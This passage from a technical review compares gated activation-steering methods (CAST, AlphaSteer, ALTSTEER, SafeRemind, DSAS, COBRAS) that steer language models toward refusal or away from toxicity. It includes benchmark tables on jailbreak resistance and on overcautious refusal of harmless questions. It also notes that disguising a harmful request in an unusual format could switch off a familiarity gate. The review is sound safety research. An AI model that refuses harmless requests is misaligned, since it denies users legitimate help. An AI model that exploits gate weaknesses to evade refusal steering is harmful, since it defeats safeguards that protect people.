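If h is (3, 4) and c points along the first axis, the part of h along c is (3, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would apply the refusal vector. The actual method also applies a nonlinear function to the part along c, and at some layers the gate applies the vector when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it. Once the condition is met, steering continues for the rest of the reply.

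Lee and colleagues built c for harmful requests by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories with ordinary instructions. An automatic search then chose the layer and threshold. They built v by contrasting reply openings such as "Sorry I can't" with ones such as "Sure! Let me" after the same instructions. In one example, a small Qwen model with the plain refusal vector declined to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST it answered, but wrongly gave the European Union as the first country.

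The gate can fail on harmless requests unlike those used to build it. Two later papers compared CAST with their own methods on Llama-3.1-8B. With CAST, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 81% to 0% in *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and from 74.6% to 0.4% in *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Kwon and colleagues traced the failure to the gate, which classified many of the mathematics questions as harmful.

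Both comparisons come from developers of competing methods, who set CAST up themselves. Including mathematics questions among the harmless examples might have prevented the failure, but a developer can't list every kind of harmless request in advance.

### AlphaSteer

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with one that it computes from the state h:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero on harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r on harmful ones.

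For harmless requests, they collect the states of many prompts at the last token and make them the columns of a matrix H. The requirement is ΔH = 0, so every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every harmless state. To find directions that satisfy this, they compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. Each eigenvalue measures how far the harmless states extend along its eigenvector, and an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that these states do not use at all. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, the matrix

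P = UUᵀ

keeps the part of a state that lies in the unused directions and removes the rest. Writing Δ = MP guarantees that ΔH = 0 for any matrix M. In practice, the method treats the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so harmless states can still receive a small push.

Sheng and colleagues use least squares to choose the M that brings MPh as close as possible to r on a set of harmful prompts, with a penalty on large entries to limit overfitting.

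For example, suppose states have only two numbers and all the collected harmless states lie on the first axis. P then deletes the first number. If the harmful state (2, 1) should receive r, the solution without the penalty multiplies r by the second number. A harmless state of (5, 0) then receives no push, and an unfamiliar harmless request with the state (4, 0.4) receives 0.4r. The constraint protects harmless requests only to the extent that they resemble the ones used to build P. However, a slightly unusual request gets a partial push, whereas CAST would add either the full vector or nothing.

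Sheng and colleagues tested the methods on seven kinds of jailbreak, with 100 harmful questions for each. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered, and accuracy on GSM8K, all in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks failed | XSTest | GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B: attacks failed | XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
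| Plain refusal vector | 100 | 71.6 | 1 | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 | 73.0 | 76.4 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

AlphaSteer stopped almost as many attacks as the plain vector, with little loss on harmless questions. If 2% of requests were jailbreaks like these and the rest resembled XSTest, Gemma would lose about 50 answers to harmless questions for each attack stopped with the plain vector, compared with about two with AlphaSteer.

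Qwen's results with the plain vector are another reason to measure more than refusals. The model still answered 71.6% of the safe XSTest questions but solved only 1% of the mathematics problems.

AlphaSteer was less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B against one attack, Cipher, which still succeeded in 37 of 100 attempts. Sheng and colleagues say they do not know how well the method works on large reasoning models.

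### ALTSTEER

Kwon and colleagues base their gate on the refusal direction itself. They build the refusal vector from harmful requests only, subtracting the average state on those the model answers from the average on those it refuses. Both groups are harmful, so the difference should contain less about harmfulness and more about refusal. The gate then averages the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the prompt and the refusal vector over all L layers:

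s = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l, v_l).

Steering begins if s is above zero. The method starts with a strong refusal vector and weakens it as the reply continues, while strengthening a second vector that makes the model more likely to explain the refusal and suggest a safe alternative.

The next table compares the models with and without ALTSTEER. The last two rows are averages over four sets of harmful requests, and the final row is calculated from the published rates.

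| | Llama-3.1-8B | With ALTSTEER | Qwen2.5-7B | With ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe XSTest questions answered | 93.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.6% | 74.3% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Harmful AdvBench requests refused | 93.5% | 92.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Harmful requests that got a safe alternative | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| Harmful requests that got an unsafe alternative | 2.1% | 13.4% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

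ALTSTEER had almost no effect on harmless requests, but it also did not increase refusals on AdvBench. In Llama, it made safe alternatives much more common and unsafe ones about six times as common. In Qwen, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, it slightly reduced the safe ones and increased the unsafe ones.

The gate may help explain why refusals did not increase. It responds to states that already point towards refusal, so it is most likely to act when the model would have refused anyway. A harmful request that the model is about to answer may not trigger it.

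On the test prompts, about 39% of which were harmful, the gate in Llama caught 76.5% of the harmful requests, and 95.9% of the requests that triggered it were harmful. These figures imply that about 2.1% of harmless prompts also triggered it. A gate that is very precise on a test set can be much less precise in use, where harmful requests may be rarer. Among 10,000 requests with 200 harmful ones, the same gate would act on 153 harmful requests and about 208 harmless ones, so more than half of its interventions would be mistakes, though not every mistake would lead to a refusal.

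Kwon and colleagues also tried a gate that used only the layer they steered. In Qwen, it triggered on almost every prompt, harmful or not. A gate that averaged over all layers avoided this failure but missed 19% of the harmful requests.

### Whether confidence plays a part

None of these studies groups requests by how likely the unsteered model was to refuse them. The log-odds model predicts that steering will first change the responses to requests that the model was about equally likely to refuse or answer, and refusal vectors would be a natural way to test this. Joad and colleagues chose equal numbers of requests that the unsteered model refused and answered, but their refusal rates combine the two groups. ALTSTEER's gate comes closest to measuring the model's inclination to refuse, but it measures the direction of the internal state, not the probability of a refusal. Kwon and colleagues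 also use the gate to decide when to steer, not to compare the effect of steering at different levels of confidence.

The refusal experiments show a crossover, but it depends on the steering strength and the type of request. The strength at which steering does more harm than good then depends on what share of requests are harmful and how much the developer values stopping a harmful answer.

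## Using confidence to decide when to intervene

If a correction helps on some inputs and hurts on others, a developer can use a gate to try to apply it only where it helps. CAST, AlphaSteer and ALTSTEER use the direction of the model's internal state to decide when to steer. Other methods from 2026 use the model's confidence. Some steer more when confidence is low, and one interrupts the model when confidence is high.

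### Steering more when the model is unsure

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If such a model attempts a problem several times, the attempts often follow the same path and fail at the same place. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, try to make at least one of a few attempts succeed. Their method, SPS, treats each paragraph of the working as a step and measures the entropy H of the next-token distribution just before the step begins. It steers only if H is above the 80th percentile of the entropies recorded on 200 practice problems. The steering strength is then

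α = 0.5 + 0.5 × (F(H) − 0.8) / 0.2,

where F(H) is the share of recorded entropies that are no higher than H. The strength is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.75 at the 90th percentile and 1 at the top. (The main text of the paper gives the simpler formula α = F(H), but an appendix explains that this would squeeze every strength into the range from 0.8 to 1.) SPS adds αd to the state at one layer until the step ends, where d is a vector of length 1.

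SPS chooses the vector d based on the model's current state. To build the vectors, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 possible next steps at each uncertain point in the practice problems and had GPT-5.6 judge which made progress. They subtracted the average state of the unproductive steps from the average state of each productive step. They then grouped the starting points into eight to ten regions by similarity of state and kept four to eight vectors for each region. During use, SPS finds the region closest to the current state and picks one of its vectors at random, so repeated attempts differ.

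The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The alternative in the second row also acts on uncertain tokens, but only by raising the temperature.

| | Qwen3-8B, single attempt | Qwen3-8B, solved in four attempts | Qwen3-14B, single attempt | Qwen3-14B, solved in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.6 | 75.2 | 70.6 | 78.6 |
| Higher temperature when unsure | 69.1 | 77.8 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
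| SPS | 71.0 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 84.4 |

Three of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem within four attempts raises the score by 3.3 points. Still, SPS had the highest average in every column. It also improved single-attempt scores, so it did more than make the model's guesses more varied.

Steering only before uncertain steps worked better than steering before every step. This comparison matters most for a confidence gate, but two other differences could explain the result. Without the gate, SPS steers about five times as many steps, and it steers the confident ones with vectors built only from uncertain steps. A fairer control would steer the same number of steps, chosen at random. The choice of vector mattered more than the gate. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the regions so that the vectors no longer matched the model's state, the share of problems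 solved in four attempts fell by up to 5% in relative terms, the largest loss from any change they tested.

### Capping the strength when the model is sure

Confidence can also limit a gate that uses another signal. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers models that describe images, to stop them from mentioning objects that are not in the image. Its method, TLVS, runs the model with and without the image at every token and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions. A large divergence means the prediction depends heavily on the image. The steering strength λ rises with the divergence along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.5. With the paper's settings, a token with the average divergence of 0.09 gets a strength of 0.14, and a token with a divergence of 0.75 gets 0.75.

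The cap then reduces λ if the model is confident. In the version that uses entropy, the method subtracts the average entropy from the current one and divides by the standard deviation, which gives H̄. The cap and the final strength are

cap = 1.5 × σ((H̄ − b)/s) and λ′ = min(λ, cap),

where σ is the logistic function and b and s are constants. Suppose b is 0, s is 1 and the image gate has chosen a strength of 1.2. If the entropy is two standard deviations below average, the cap is 0.18 and steering almost stops. If the entropy is two standard deviations above average, the cap is 1.32 and the full 1.2 applies.

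Such a limit is useful because a clear photograph of a banana changes the prediction a lot but leaves the model in little doubt. A gate based only on the image's effect would steer strongly there, even though nothing needs correcting. However, the limit would also weaken the correction when the model is confident about an object that isn't in the image.

On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, steering with adaptive strength did better than steering every token equally:

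| | LLaVA-1.5-7B: descriptions with invented content | LLaVA-1.5-7B: real objects mentioned | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: descriptions with invented content | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.4% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Fixed strength | 28.1% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Adaptive strength | 19.7% | 51.8% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

Steering at a fixed strength also made both models mention fewer of the objects that were in the picture. Adaptive steering avoided nearly all of that drop, but it doubled the time per token because the model has to run twice.

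These gains are good evidence for steering where the image matters, but weak evidence for the cap, because no experiment removes the cap alone. By default, the experiments used a margin-based measure of confidence instead of entropy, with an upper bound of 2.0. The image gate's output never exceeds 1.5, so the cap may rarely have had any effect.

### Interrupting the model when it is sure

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, instead intervene when confidence is high. They gave 100 harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and had GPT-4.1 label each paragraph of its reasoning, which left 87 usable responses. The model questioned whether the request was safe in 15% of the paragraphs in responses that ended safely and 4% of the paragraphs in those that did not.

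Entropy averaged 1.296 just before the 92 questioning paragraphs and 1.473 before the other 887 (p = 0.032). Kim and colleagues infer that the model commits to a course when entropy drops, and that a reminder at that point gives it a chance to reconsider.

The entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the first token of the next paragraph. If the model is about to write "Wait", low entropy may reflect only a high probability of that word, rather than confidence in a harmful plan. The difference is also small and comes from one model. Paragraphs from the same response are probably not independent, which would make the reported p-value too small.

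SafeRemind, a method built on this finding, checks the entropy at each line break in the model's reasoning. If the entropy is below 0.5, it inserts a fixed text that begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" and lists kinds of harm. It does this at most once per response. On 100 harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 53% to 90% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 98% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

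The next table compares rules for placing the reminder in the smaller model. The last column assumes that 2% of requests are harmful and uses the same calculation as for refusal vectors.

| When the reminder appears | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Wrongful refusals per unsafe answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 4.4% | |
| In the working of every response | 100% | 31.6% | 28 |
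| Entropy below 0.5 (SafeRemind) | 90% | 19.2% | 20 |
| Entropy below 1.0 | 94% | 27.2% | 27 |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90% | 24.4% | 26 |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86% | 18.4% | 21 |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 73% | 8.8% | 11 |

The gate is clearly less disruptive than a reminder in every response, and it preserves more mathematical ability. Accuracy on a set of 500 problems was 88.4% with no reminder, 86.2% with SafeRemind and 79.6% with a reminder in every response.

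But the table is weak evidence that low entropy is the right time to insert the reminder. Inserting it when entropy was above 1.0, the reverse of the proposed rule, produced four fewer safe responses out of 100 and two fewer refusals out of 250 harmless requests. Differences this small could be due to chance. Most responses have many line breaks, some with high entropy and some with low, so either rule will usually trigger the reminder at some point. Kim and colleagues did not test a reminder at a random line break, which would show whether the timing matters.

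### What each rule assumes

The rules "steer more when the model is unsure" and "interrupt when the model is sure" would conflict if a developer applied both to the same decision. SPS leaves confident steps in a mathematical argument alone because they are probably right. But when a model is working on a harmful request, its confidence about the next token indicates at most how settled its course is, and that course may be to comply.

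Reminders and steering vectors also differ in the harm they do when no correction is needed. A model can answer a reminder with "no, this is harmless" and continue, but a steering vector changes the model's internal state whether or not the change is needed. Reminders still do some harm, as the rise in refusals of harmless requests shows.

The choice between the rules comes down to accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose an intervention corrects a share f of wrong answers and spoils a share s of right ones. If the model's accuracy is a, the net gain per answer is

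(1 − a)f − as,

which is positive when a is below f/(f + s). If f is 30% and s is 10%, intervening pays as long as accuracy is below 75%. Confidence is useful to a gate only if it indicates which side of that line an answer is on.

In an invented example with those values of f and s, a model gives 300 answers, 100 at each of three confidence levels, measured by top probability. Each cell shows a group's accuracy and the net number of right answers gained by intervening on that group.

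| Top probability | Well calibrated | Overconfident | Most confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60%: +6 | 50%: +10 | 80%: −2 |
| 0.80 | 80%: −2 | 65%: +4 | 70%: +2 |
| 0.95 | 95%: −8 | 80%: −2 | 40%: +14 |

Three simple rules then have these totals:

| Rule | Well calibrated | Overconfident | Most confident when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on every answer | −4 | +12 | +14 |
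| Intervene below 0.75 | +6 | +10 | −2 |
| Intervene above 0.90 | −8 | −2 | +14 |

If the model is well calibrated, intervening when it is unsure is the only one of the three rules that helps. If the model is overconfident, that rule misses answers that need correcting and does worse than intervening everywhere. The developer can fix this by raising the confidence threshold to 0.90, which brings the gain to 14. If the model is most confident when it is wrong, as it might be on questions with a false description of a picture, raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves a net gain of zero. In that case, only a rule that targets confident answers does better than intervening everywhere.

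The example holds f and s fixed, but in practice they also change with confidence. A small intervention reverses a near-tie more easily than a confident answer. A gate that finds errors may still trigger interventions that cannot correct them, since confidence was poor at identifying the fixable errors in *LEV*. The choice of score also matters. Balogh used average probability to recommend skipping GPT-2's last MLP at full consensus, but skipping it there would have raised perplexity.

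Miscalibration can also change how often a gate acts. If post-training lowers entropy everywhere, a gate that steers above a fixed entropy acts too rarely, and one that interrupts below a fixed entropy acts too often. SafeRemind adds reminders below a fixed entropy of 0.5, so a model with lower entropy would receive more reminders, and probably refuse more harmless requests, even if its judgement had not changed. SPS avoids this problem on questions like its practice problems because it sets its threshold as a percentile of the same model's entropies on those problems. A new kind of question could still have a different spread of entropies.

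### Gates that use the internal state

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision when to steer from the choice of vector. Their method, DSAS, can adjust almost any steering method. If h is a token's state at some layer and T(h) is the state after full steering, the method uses

h′ = (1 − g)h + g·T(h),

where the gate g lies between 0 and 1. For a steering vector v with strength α, this is simply h + gαv. A logistic regression at each layer computes g as the estimated probability that the state comes from text with the unwanted behaviour. In the main experiment, it learned to do so from only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The model's confidence in its next token plays no part.

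Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared toxicity at settings that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the models' replies, in percent:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Steering vector on every token | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Same method with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
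| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

This tests gating more directly than the SPS and SafeRemind experiments do, because it compares selective steering with steering everywhere at the same loss of ability. The gate mostly leaves harmless text alone, so the developer can use a stronger vector on the rest. The comparison with CAST, AlphaSteer and MERA is less reliable because it depends on the DSAS paper's own setup of those methods.

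DSAS also works as a simple feedback loop. Each layer's gate reads the state after earlier layers have steered it, so if the state has already moved away from the toxic examples, g falls and the later layers push less. MERA, a method by Hedström and colleagues (2025), uses feedback more explicitly. It looks for the shortest vector that brings a classifier's estimate down to a chosen target. For a linear classifier with weights w, if the state's log-odds of being unwanted are z and the target is z*, the push is

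(z* − z)w/‖w‖² when z is above z*, and zero otherwise.

With a target of −1, a state at 2 moves by 3 units of log-odds, a state at 0 moves by 1, and a state at −2 stays where it is.

Both methods rely on a classifier that may misclassify text unlike its training examples. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with COBRAS, which weakens or switches off steering on unfamiliar prompts. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues point out that the model's internal state on a prompt can align with the unwanted direction even when it is far from every example used to build the steering. In their experiments, several strong steering methods improved truthfulness but substantially lowered scores on MMLU and school mathematics.

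COBRAS measures the angle d between the prompt's state and each example, and gives the example a closeness of exp(−d²/2b), where b sets how quickly closeness falls as the angle grows. It then takes two weighted sums of closeness, one over the desired examples and one over the unwanted ones, using weights fitted beforehand. The unfamiliarity score u is minus the logarithm of the product of the two sums.

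Suppose there is one example of each kind, each with a weight of 1, and b is 0.1. A state 0.2 radians from both examples scores 0.4, and a state 1 radian from both scores 10. To judge whether a score is unusual, COBRAS compares it with the scores of held-out prompts from the task it was built for. If 990 of 1,000 such prompts have lower scores, the new prompt is at the 99th percentile, and the steering data offer little support for changing it. Dalili and colleagues report that across four models, COBRAS largely preserved performance on tasks unrelated to the steering.

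Familiarity differs from confidence. If an arithmetic problem looks nothing like the examples, COBRAS would leave the model's answer alone whether the model was almost certain or very unsure. This kind of gate could be dangerous for a refusal vector, because an attacker might switch off the steering by disguising a harmful request in an unusual format.

### When the gate is wrong

A gate that outputs a probability has a calibration separate from the language model's. On 600 comments not used in its training, half of them toxic, the DSAS gate had an ECE of 0.025 to 0.049 across the three models. Despite being well calibrated, it misclassified 20–24% of the comments. It was less accurate at locating toxicity within a comment. Given one toxic and one harmless token from the same comment, it ranked the toxic one higher 70–76% of the time.

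As with ALTSTEER's gate, performance on the test set does not carry over to ordinary traffic. If only 2% of texts are toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise look the same as in the test, a gate value of 0.5 corresponds to a 2% probability that the text is toxic, and a value of 0.9 to about 16%. DSAS would still apply half of the full steering in the first case and nine tenths in the second. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that the gate only has to rank states correctly, because the overall strength can compensate. Adjusting the strength can correct the average push, but it does not fix the steering of harmless texts that the gate ranks too high.

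A gate can also fail by intervening too often or too rarely. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training data, the classifier's output settled near 0.5 for every state, so DSAS steered them all at about half strength. They regard this as a safe fallback because it is no worse than the original method. But a developer who added the gate to protect harmless requests would lose that protection and might not notice. In Gemma, CAST's yes-or-no gate rarely triggered, which left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 53.1% but lowered toxicity only from 18.5% to 14.1%.

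A developer can choose whether a gate that does no better than guessing steers everything at half strength or doesn't steer at all. One variant of DSAS turns such gates off by multiplying g by 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy of that layer's classifier on held-out examples, or by zero if A is below one half. A classifier that is right 75% of the time then gets half its usual influence. Turning off useless gates is better if needless steering is the main worry, but worse if the steering is there to block dangerous answers.
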